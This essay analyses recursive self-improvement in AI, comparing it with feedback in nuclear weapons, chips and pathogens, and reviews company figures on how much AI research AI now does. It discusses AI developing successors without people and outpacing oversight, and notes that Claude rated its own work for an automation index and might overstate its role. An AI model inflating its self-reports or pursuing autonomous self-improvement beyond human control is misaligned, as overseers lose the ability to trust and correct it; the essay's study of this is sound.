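# Self-reinforcing AI progress and how it differs from earlier dual-use technologies

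## The claim that AI can speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build more capable AI, which then contributes more to further development. AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so some feedback already exists, but people disagree about how strong it is. Weak feedback would do little more than make AI companies more productive, while strong feedback could produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

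Many people meet the idea through a comparison with nuclear weapons. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, made it in a talk at a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. Raskin said, "nukes don't make stronger nukes. But AI makes stronger AI." A video of the talk, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), went online on 5 April and has drawn more than three million views. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used almost the same line in April in a lecture at the Frontiers Forum, *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023). It is unclear who coined it. Raskin had called Harari a friend in the March talk and quoted a different nuclear comparison of his, so either man may have got the line from the other.

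Harris and Harari drew different lessons from the claim that AI can speed up its own development. Harris spoke of an arms race that strengthens every other arms race, because better AI would also help people make other weapons. Harari concluded that governments must act before AI gets out of control. As a first step, he asked them to ban the public release of more powerful tools until developers had made them safe, while letting research continue. That remedy fits the argument rather poorly, because AI can help build better AI inside the laboratory, before any public release.

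Raskin's evidence in 2023 was thin by later standards. In one experiment, a language model wrote new text, picked out the portions that raised its score on a test, and trained on them. In another, a model that had learned from records of code changes made a quarter of the code about two and a half times faster, though Raskin conceded that nobody had yet fully applied it to its own code. The last example was Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which could turn videos and podcasts into more training text. In all three, AI contributed to AI development, but as Raskin described them, none showed an improved system going on to make a bigger improvement than the one before it. The "double exponential curve" that Raskin forecast would need something like that. In a later interview, Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin based the claim on automated coding instead, and added that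 whoever gets there first could in theory gain a runaway lead.

### Good's argument

The argument that AI can speed up its own development is more than sixty years old. The statistician I. J. Good sketched it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), arguing that once engineers have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one. Good (1962) outlined how this could be done. Engineers would build a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, spend more to reach that of a baby and then of a "baby Newton", teach the machine how it was built, and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

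The most widely quoted version of this claim comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

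Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*. The date was wrong, but that does not invalidate his reasoning. The weak point in his reasoning is the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

To see why, suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds one that scores 150, which builds one that scores 175, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. However long this continues, every machine designs a better one, but the score never reaches 200. Good therefore needed a further premise about the size of successive gains. The philosopher David Chalmers made such a premise explicit when he restated the argument in *The Singularity*. His "proportionality thesis" is that increases in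 intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Tom Cunningham's survey *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). This is an empirical claim that could be false. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons an explosion might not follow. New ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, or some input other than intelligence may run short.

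Another difference is that Good began with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, while today's claim begins with systems that do some of the work of AI research alongside people. That starting point is easier to believe, but the claim depends more on what happens afterwards.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, divides the work of building one into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. AI research and development (AI R&D) covers both.

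Developing an AI model usually starts with a researcher's idea, such as a different mixture of training data or a change to the network's structure. Someone turns the idea into code and tries it on a small model, because trying it on a large one would cost too much. Most ideas fail at this stage. Those that work are used in a long training run, which may use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further rounds of training then shape how the model behaves, and the developer tests its abilities and checks for dangerous behaviour before deciding whether to release it.

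During training, software adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the model better at a task such as predicting missing words. Running the model, called inference, means using those weights to produce answers or carry out work. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so a chatbot does not improve by answering questions. Improving it takes another round of development, which usually produces a new model.

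"Self-improvement" is therefore a loose term. The LessWrong forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, from a "hard" version, in which an AI rewrites its own design and keeps its memories and goals. The easy version is enough to create the feedback loop.

In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, runs it, and keeps the changes that help. Fortune (2026) reported that 20 of the agent's changes sped up training by 11% when Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the system overnight on a company model and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. In Karpathy's experiment, the agent improved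 a different and much smaller model than the one it was running on, so the gain did not improve the agent itself.

All of this takes computing power, or compute. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between compute used to train the final model, to run experiments, and to operate finished models, some of which are now used as research assistants. These uses compete, because a chip that is running an AI researcher cannot at the same time run the experiment that the researcher has proposed.

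Developers can make AI more capable by using more compute or through software progress, which means getting more from the same hardware with better algorithms, data and methods. One way to measure software progress is to track how much training it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. Software gains can take effect sooner than hardware gains, because a developer can apply a better algorithm to chips it already has, whereas more compute requires factories, power and money. A very fast feedback loop would therefore probably have to come from software progress.

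AI is also a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and harmful or military uses. Harari gave the standard example of nuclear technology, which can destroy a civilisation or supply it with plentiful energy. With AI, the same ability can serve both kinds of use. Harris and Raskin described pasting the code of an email server into a GPT model, which listed the weaknesses and wrote a program to exploit them. A defender could use the same list to repair the server. AI R&D also relies on reading and writing code every day, so a developer who trains a model to be a better research engineer may well end up with a better hacker. The slogan relies on the unargued assumption that nuclear technology and other dual-use technologies lack any comparable feedback.

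### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

The term became common on social media in mid-2026, after Anthropic's report, and people often use it to mean different things. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted these uses in a 2026 note. According to the note, everyone agrees that the term refers to models' capabilities feeding back into the improvement of models, but people disagree about how much feedback there must be for the term to apply.

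Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback in which AI contributes to its own development, and in this sense it has already begun. METR lists Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and LessWrong in this group. The philosopher Toby Ord also belongs in it, since *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term "very inclusively", for cases where humans still do almost all of the work, where AI does all of it, and where the gains quickly fizzle out.

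A stricter use of the term requires feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. For example, something might double in a year, then in six months, then in three, instead of doubling every year as it would under exponential growth. METR classifies the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as using the term this way. His Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, sets three conditions: the loop must be closed, each model must yield bigger improvements than the last, and the process must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert doubts that they will hold. He predicts "lossy" self-improvement, in which AI becomes central to building AI but friction reduces the gains, and progress in hindsight looks closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

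In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark use the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and they write that "we are not there yet". According to Cunningham, Clark uses the term more broadly in a later newsletter, which distinguishes a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI companies.

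Full autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate, so these do not form a single scale with full autonomy at the top. A laboratory with no human staff might make discoveries more and more slowly as the easy ones ran out. Progress might also keep speeding up while people chose every research direction, if AI did the remaining work well enough. Cunningham and colleagues criticize some writers for treating full automation as sufficient for acceleration, and their models show that it isn't.

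The confusion has practical effects. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to Anthropic's "early signs" that AI was helping to speed up AI research, which is the weakest sense. The same article reported Clark's estimate of a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, which is the autonomous sense. A reader could easily take the signs as partial confirmation of the forecast. The broad meaning is the better default because it leaves the strength of the feedback to be measured, and anyone who means something stronger can say so. METR's researchers gave up the term for technical purposes and instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", which Cunningham and colleagues define as accelerating progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The condition about inputs is important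 because AI companies have been buying more chips and hiring more people for years, so rapid progress alone does not show that there is a feedback loop.

### The links in the claim

The slogan packs several claims into one sentence. Someone who concludes from it that AI poses a distinctive danger has to accept roughly the following:

1. AI does a substantial share of the work of AI research.
2. This makes AI research as a whole go faster.
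3. Faster research produces AI that speeds research up further, and the gains compound.
4. The resulting growth outruns society's ability to understand it and respond.

Each of these needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path, and the same applies here.

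AI can greatly speed up some tasks in a project without speeding up the whole project as much, because the other tasks still take time. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that half to nothing, the project finishes only twice as fast. As Anthropic's engineers merged more AI-written code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. A figure for uplift, the ratio of output with AI to output without it, therefore needs to specify what it measures. A tenfold uplift on one task can mean a small uplift for the researcher and a smaller one for the company's overall progress.

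Faster research does not necessarily compound. If AI doubled the pace of research once, progress would continue at twice the old rate without accelerating further. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes a "recursive gain", in which a system helps to produce one successor better able to make the next improvement, from recursive self-improvement, which requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems.

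Cunningham and colleagues quantify this point with what they call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 5% more capable, and that models 10% more capable would find new improvements 6% faster. The original 10% gain would then speed up discovery by 3%. Because the steps multiply, researchers can infer little about the loop from strong evidence about one step until they have measured the other.

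Even if AI progress compounds, much of the world might not keep pace. The same authors allow that AI might improve rapidly at "narrow" abilities, such as optimising the training of other AI, without a matching gain in the "broad" abilities that matter to the economy. Some processes also cannot be sped up. Favaro and Clark observe that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward.

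Slow institutions could also be the problem. Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's capacity to understand and respond. This worry does not strictly depend on compounding. A regulator that needs three years to write a rule would struggle if AI research became five times faster, even if it never sped up again.

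## How AI's feedback differs from that of nuclear weapons and other technologies

No nuclear weapon has ever designed another, as Raskin pointed out. But nuclear technology has several feedback loops of its own. In a hydrogen bomb, for example, a small nuclear explosion sets off a much larger one. Whether AI is different depends on what each generation of a technology contributes to the next and what people still have to add.

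### Feedback in nuclear technology

The best-known example is the nuclear chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. If every split caused two more, about 80 doublings, taking roughly a millionth of a second, would be enough to split most of a kilogram of uranium. But the reaction soon blows the device apart. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *Kilotons per kilogram* that only about 1.3% of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split. The growth also stays inside one device, so it contributes nothing to the next bomb.

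Feedback in nuclear reactors is slower. Some of the uranium in a reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes extracting plutonium from spent fuel as one route to a nuclear explosive, alongside enriching uranium in centrifuges. Plutonium can also fuel another reactor, and a "breeder" reactor makes more fuel than it consumes, so over some years it can supply a second reactor like itself. This feedback passes from one machine to the next, but it carries only fuel, so the second reactor is no better than the first unless engineers have improved the design in the meantime.

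The hydrogen bomb comes closest to refuting the slogan that nuclear weapons don't make stronger nuclear weapons. It contains an ordinary atomic bomb, the primary, whose radiation compresses a capsule of fusion fuel. The fusion releases neutrons, which split more uranium. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), that last step provides at least half the energy in most designs. In July 1954 the physicist Edward Teller told a secret government committee that his laboratory was working on a 1,000-megaton bomb, Gnomon, which would serve as the primary for a 10,000-megaton bomb, Sundial. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) Nobody tested either one. If they had worked, one nuclear weapon would have set off another ten times as strong. Even so, Teller's colleagues would have had to design both stages beforehand, and the explosion could not have added another.

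Test explosions are a better parallel to AI research, because exploding one weapon helped people design the next. In March 1954 the American Castle Bravo test produced 15 megatons, far more than the scientists had expected, which showed them that their calculations were wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing from late 1958 until 1961. Their stockpiles kept growing during the pause, but Wellerstein writes that the lack of tests stifled innovation in the warheads themselves. The Americans then set off more than 30 devices in 1962, and he thinks the breakthroughs behind later lightweight warheads probably first appeared in that series.

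People still had to make sense of the results. The Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded, relied on a more efficient way of transferring energy from the primary to the fusion stage. Yuri Trutnev and Yuri Babaev, both young physicists, had developed the method, and a test in February 1958 confirmed that it worked. It helped the designers make the bomb more than twice as powerful as an abandoned 1956 bomb of the same size and weight. But Andrei Sakharov, Trutnev, Babaev and their colleagues needed four months of intense work to turn the method into a new weapon. Near the end, a colleague decided that the design would fail. Sakharov disagreed but lacked the mathematical tools to prove it, so he made some last-minute changes to reduce the risk. The bomb worked, and the test gave the Soviet Union more data but no additional physicists to interpret it.

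In every nuclear feedback, the output, whether neutrons, plutonium or test data, can help produce the next device but cannot design it. A government that wanted more weapon designers had to recruit and train them, which took years.

### Fast growth without self-improvement

The explosive yield of nuclear weapons grew quickly, even though the weapons did not help design their successors. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons in August 1945, and Tsar Bomba had a yield of about 50 megatons in October 1961. That is a 3,300-fold increase in 16 years, or one doubling every 16 months on average.

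Most of the growth in record explosive yield came early. The first American hydrogen device produced 10 megatons in November 1952, so the record rose almost 700-fold in a little over seven years and then only fivefold in the next nine. The doubling time went from about nine months to nearly four years. This is the opposite of super-exponential growth, and it is what one would expect if most of the increase came from a single idea, using fission to ignite fusion.

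Software progress in AI has been about as fast as that early growth in explosive yield. Cunningham and colleagues reported a 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2, which also took seven years. The similarity is a coincidence, since yield and training efficiency are very different quantities, but it shows that growth this fast is not evidence that a technology is improving itself.

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a mathematical reason for keeping speed and feedback apart. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

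R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and the building of a successor, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If a gain could make later research 10% more productive, 60% of that benefit survives, and the next improvement becomes 8% harder to find, then R is 0.6 × 10 / 8, or 0.75, and the effect of the gain shrinks with each development cycle. If 90% of the benefit survived, R would be about 1.1 and the effect would grow.

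In Burtsev's basic model, money, staff and computing power make progress faster but don't appear in the formula for whether gains amplify. This fits the nuclear case, where two governments put great effort into weapons that contributed little to their own design. The model also implies that just above the threshold, gains amplify so slowly that the result looks like ordinary progress, so a steady trend does not rule out self-amplifying feedback.

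Yields stopped rising after 1961, partly because bigger bombs had become less useful. A 10-megaton bomb does moderate blast damage out to about 9 miles, and a 100-megaton bomb out to only about 20. Because a bomb's weight rises roughly in line with its yield, ten of the smaller bombs weigh about as much as the big one, but they cover twice the area. More accurate missiles also reduced the need for huge explosions. Designers stopped trying to make weapons as big as possible but kept improving them. The W-76, a modern American warhead, produces 100 kilotons and weighs only 164 kilograms, which makes it about 180 times as powerful for its weight as the Hiroshima bomb.

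Teller seems to have foreseen where pursuing ever larger bombs would lead. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) retells a colleague's story that Teller kept a list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard during the war, with a delivery method for each. The method for the largest was "Backyard", because it would probably kill everyone on Earth wherever it went off.

The push for bigger bombs ended partly because they had become less useful and partly because of a political decision. In 1962 a weapons scientist remarked that no known target justified a very high-yield bomb, but in March 1963 the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, still set a formal requirement for one. The treaty that banned atmospheric tests later that year effectively ruled it out.

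A bomb can be too big for any target, so demand for bigger bombs can fade. It would be risky to expect the same of AI, because it is hard to imagine a company having no use for research software that finds more good ideas. Klyman and Piliero list advantages that "don't plateau" among the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, though they do not argue the point at length.

### Machine tools, chips and pathogens

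Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can exaggerate how unusual AI is, because nuclear weapons contribute so little to their own design. Many other technologies contribute more to theirs. A lathe can cut the screws and shafts of a more accurate lathe, and machinists have improved their tools in this way for centuries. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement could apply to "almost any technology since the dawn of humanity".

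Computer chips, unlike nuclear weapons, help design their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives them as an earlier example of feedback, since better chips run better chip-design software. Engineers depend on this software because they could not arrange billions of transistors by hand. Yet chip makers have needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace of improvement. The software carries out the layouts and checks that engineers ask for, while the engineers decide what the next chip should be.

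Research on pathogens is a standard example of dual use, because the same experiment might help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Pathogens have a different kind of feedback from AI's. A virus copies itself inside its host, so a small release can grow into an epidemic without further work by the person responsible. Chan and colleagues contrast this with vaccines, which people have to manufacture, distribute and give to one recipient at a time. That asymmetry makes pathogens very dangerous, but it comes from self-reproduction, and the copies are mostly the same as the original. Viruses do mutate, and natural selection can favour strains that spread more easily, but selection works without any understanding of the virus, and nothing it produces helps anyone do better research.

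A technology can therefore reinforce its own spread without improving itself. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) makes a similar distinction, treating the full automation of production alone, which would let machines replicate themselves, as a separate case.

AI could combine reproduction with improvement. A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, and if the model can do research, the copies can work on its successor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two effects in a formal model. "Efficiency" is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, so raising it is like adding automated researchers. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

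Having more researchers may not make up for their being less able. The paper considers a simple model in which it always does, so that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. If the paper is right, a company could run a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher and still get stuck on problems that none of them can solve. The copies would have to be able to do more of the work, as well as do it more cheaply.

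### How much of its successor AI supplies

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier technologies had feedback, but suggest that "how much AI systems would contribute to producing the next generation" may be new. On this view, AI differs from chips in degree, though the difference could be large. As AI takes over more of the tasks in AI research, each software advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one.

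If AI does half of a project's work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project can finish at most twice as fast. That limit rises to ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the work, and a hundred times at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises the limit far more than going from nothing to 50%, even though it covers much less of the work. At 100%, people no longer set any limit, although experiments and training runs would still take time.

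So AI differs from earlier technologies by degree, but a difference of degree can become very large near the end of the scale.

AI's effect on the number of researchers would be even less familiar, because until now the only way to get another researcher has been to raise and educate a person. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

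Chan and colleagues write that at full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would enlarge the workforce of AI systems doing research 100-fold over months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's systems, which nobody can know yet. It also leaves out the computing power those systems would need for their experiments. Even so, the rate of change would be unprecedented in the history of machine tools or chips.

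The share of inputs that AI supplies is a problematic test because the answer depends on which inputs one counts. Chan and colleagues count research tasks, but an AI company also needs chips, electricity and data. Even a laboratory with no human researchers would still have to buy chips. If one counts everything that goes into a new model, AI's share is lower and may stay lower for a long time. Outsiders cannot calculate AI's share by cost, because companies have not published how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues list that breakdown among the figures they would like companies to release.

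A large share doesn't guarantee accelerating growth either. Sienicki and Sienicki note that AI might produce much more research without that research leading to better systems. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

Feedback loops in different technologies can also strengthen each other. AI already helps engineers design chips, and better chips make it cheaper to train and run AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links between research sectors, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it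 suggests that a small contribution to chip research could matter a good deal if AI had already taken over software research. A comparison that treats AI and chips as separate technologies would then understate the feedback.

### Disputes over the nuclear analogy

Many people object to any comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Their objections are often good, but most concern who should control AI and how, and have little bearing on the argument about feedback.

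Klyman and Piliero accept that AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use, could both be catastrophic, and both depend on scarce physical inputs that few countries can produce. But they think the differences matter more. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can tell civilian from military use fairly clearly. That is harder with AI, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI is also much more widely distributed. Companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two, and once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can do much to stop it spreading. Klyman and Piliero therefore want governments to focus less on restricting the technology and more on agreeing on how to use it.

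That is a strong argument against copying nuclear controls. But self-improvement is not among the article's ten differences, and the article takes no position on it. The wide distribution of AI could even make the feedback stronger. In an extension of Burtsev's model, several research groups that learn from each other can together pass the point where gains amplify, even if each would stay below it alone. An improvement at one company gives another better tools, and some of the benefit eventually comes back to the first. Slowing down one company might therefore do little to stop the process.

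The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites the burden of enforcing nuclear non-proliferation, which has taken decades of diplomacy and even military conflict, as a reason to set a high bar for similar measures on AI. This objection doesn't refute the feedback argument either, because the difficulty of enforcing a remedy has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

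The US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some commentators argued that no government would let a private company dictate terms over nuclear weapons, so none should tolerate it with AI. Dwarkesh Patel disagreed in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), arguing that a bomb does one thing, while AI is "closer to the process of industrialization itself". The Industrial Revolution also led to terrible weapons, including chemical and eventually nuclear ones, and free societies banned or regulated particular uses without giving the government control of every factory. Patel thinks they should treat AI the same way. Patel also expects several companies to have similar abilities, so that the government doesn't depend on a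 single company's monopoly.

This is a persuasive argument about political power, but it does not show that AI's feedback is weak, and Patel does not believe that it is. The same essay lists slowing recursive self-improvement to a pace that people can monitor as one of the costly safety measures that companies are unlikely to take unless their competitors do too. By November Patel was more emphatic. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes him as saying that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were "only a couple of years away", and possibly only months. If he is right, rules about end uses would have the same gap as Harari's proposed ban on public releases, since neither would cover research inside a company.

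The comparison with industry can also support an objection to the feedback argument. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the mines supplied coal for more steam engines. Machine shops built better machines for other machine shops. Despite many such feedback loops, the Industrial Revolution unfolded over generations. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, likens talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Horsepower did increase enormously, but it was only one part of the transformation. By the same reasoning, more machine intelligence might not achieve much until factories, energy supplies, data and institutions have changed as well.

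This is a stronger challenge than any of the objections about control because it disputes how much a single input can do. The obvious reply is that horsepower replaced muscle, while people went on inventing the machines. A steam engine could drive a lathe but couldn't design a better one. If AI takes over the inventing, it removes a limit that held throughout the Industrial Revolution. Other inputs could still run short, but the historical comparison becomes less reassuring as AI does more of the research.

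## How much of the work of building AI is now done by AI

Nearly everything that outsiders know about AI's share of AI research comes from the companies doing the research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic and OpenAI have since published a good deal more, but they count different things. Some of their figures are for lines of code, some are for tasks, and others are for the hours that AI agents spend running. (An agent is an AI system that works through a job in many steps, running code and using other software as it goes.)

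### Lines of code

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run code.

Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. That estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure of 80% covers only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. The 80% figure is probably too low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from ordinary software that generates code automatically.

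Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it started to climb in 2025, when Claude began running code instead of just suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. The company warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

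If Claude wrote 80% of the code, a good part of the other 20% is probably Claude's untraced work or the output of other software. If people had written all of that 20%, they would have written 1.6 times as much code as in 2024, because the total is eight times as large. That is hard to believe of a company where one employee mentioned not having written any code for about five months.

Code has also multiplied outside the AI companies. Programmers made roughly a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 on GitHub, the site where they build most of the world's software. By mid-2026 the rate was 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. This increase does not mean that programmers had become 14 times as productive.

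Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, as Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out in an analysis of the eightfold figure. To estimate research output from the amount of code, Kwa has to assume that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. If an AI uses ten lines where an engineer would have used five, the line count doubles even though the AI has done no more work.

Google's figure is even harder to apply to AI research. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that AI's share of the company's new code rose from a quarter in October 2024 to half in late 2025 and about three-quarters in 2026, with engineers reviewing the results. But this share covers new code across the company, which makes many products besides AI models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, added that agents and engineers together had completed one complex code migration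 six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. But Pichai chose the example, and a migration, which moves existing software to a new system, has a clear end point that most research lacks.

Incentives can also inflate these numbers. Google has in some cases tied AI tool use to performance reviews, and Meta wanted 65% of the engineers on some teams to use AI for more than three-quarters of their code in the first half of 2026. A target like that gives staff a reason to use AI even where it doesn't help. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which makes its figures a little more informative.

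### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure all of AI R&D, including the parts that involve no code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the work AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. To measure AI's share of the work, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

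The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
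| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it | Nothing |

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model's training data contains too little chemistry. At AL3, they might tell an agent which data to add and which test runs to start, and check each result before going on. At AL4, they might ask the agent to find out whether more chemistry would help, and then read its report. At AL5, the AI itself would have found the weakness and fixed it.

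Anthropic sampled tasks from internal work records, including Slack messages, and relied largely on Claude to rate them. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, including the work it led. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Subtracting the work Claude led leaves about two-thirds in which a person still closely directed Claude, the most common arrangement.

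Claude was assessing its own work, so the 26% figure is too high if Claude overstated its role. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The rise since February is harder to dismiss, because a constant bias would have raised the early figures too. Even so, the line between collaborating and leading is blurry. If many tasks were already close to it in the spring, a modest improvement in the agents could have moved many of them across it within a few months.

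A sample of work records could also miss some of the research that people still do themselves. An agent leaves a written trace of almost everything it does, but two researchers who decide on the next experiment over lunch may not write anything down.

An earlier study shows how much these estimates depend on definitions. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. Respondents said they used Claude in 60% of their work, and most said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of it. Full delegation sounds more demanding than having Claude lead under supervision, so it should cover less work, yet six months later the index put AI-led work at under 1%. Either most of the survey answers were close to zero, or the survey and the index measured different things.

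Anthropic thinks any frontier developer could produce the same index from its own data and have a third party validate it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Until another company does, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's 26% is typical.

### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that agents therefore ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours that a person worked. This is possible because researchers run several agents at once, and those agents start others. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

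The number counts the hours agents worked, so it doesn't mean that AI did three times as much research as people did. An agent might finish in ten minutes what would take a person all day, or run all night on an idea that fails. Running the same agents on slower chips would raise the figure, because they would need more hours for the same work. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its data miss some use of agents because the tools keep changing.

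Hours alone are a poor measure of how much work AI does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This is about twice OpenAI's ratio, but the study also covers sales and other non-technical staff, so the two ratios can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If that number held day and night, the agents worked about five million hours a week, as much as 126,000 people working 40 hours each. Anthropic clearly did not gain the research output of that many extra people.

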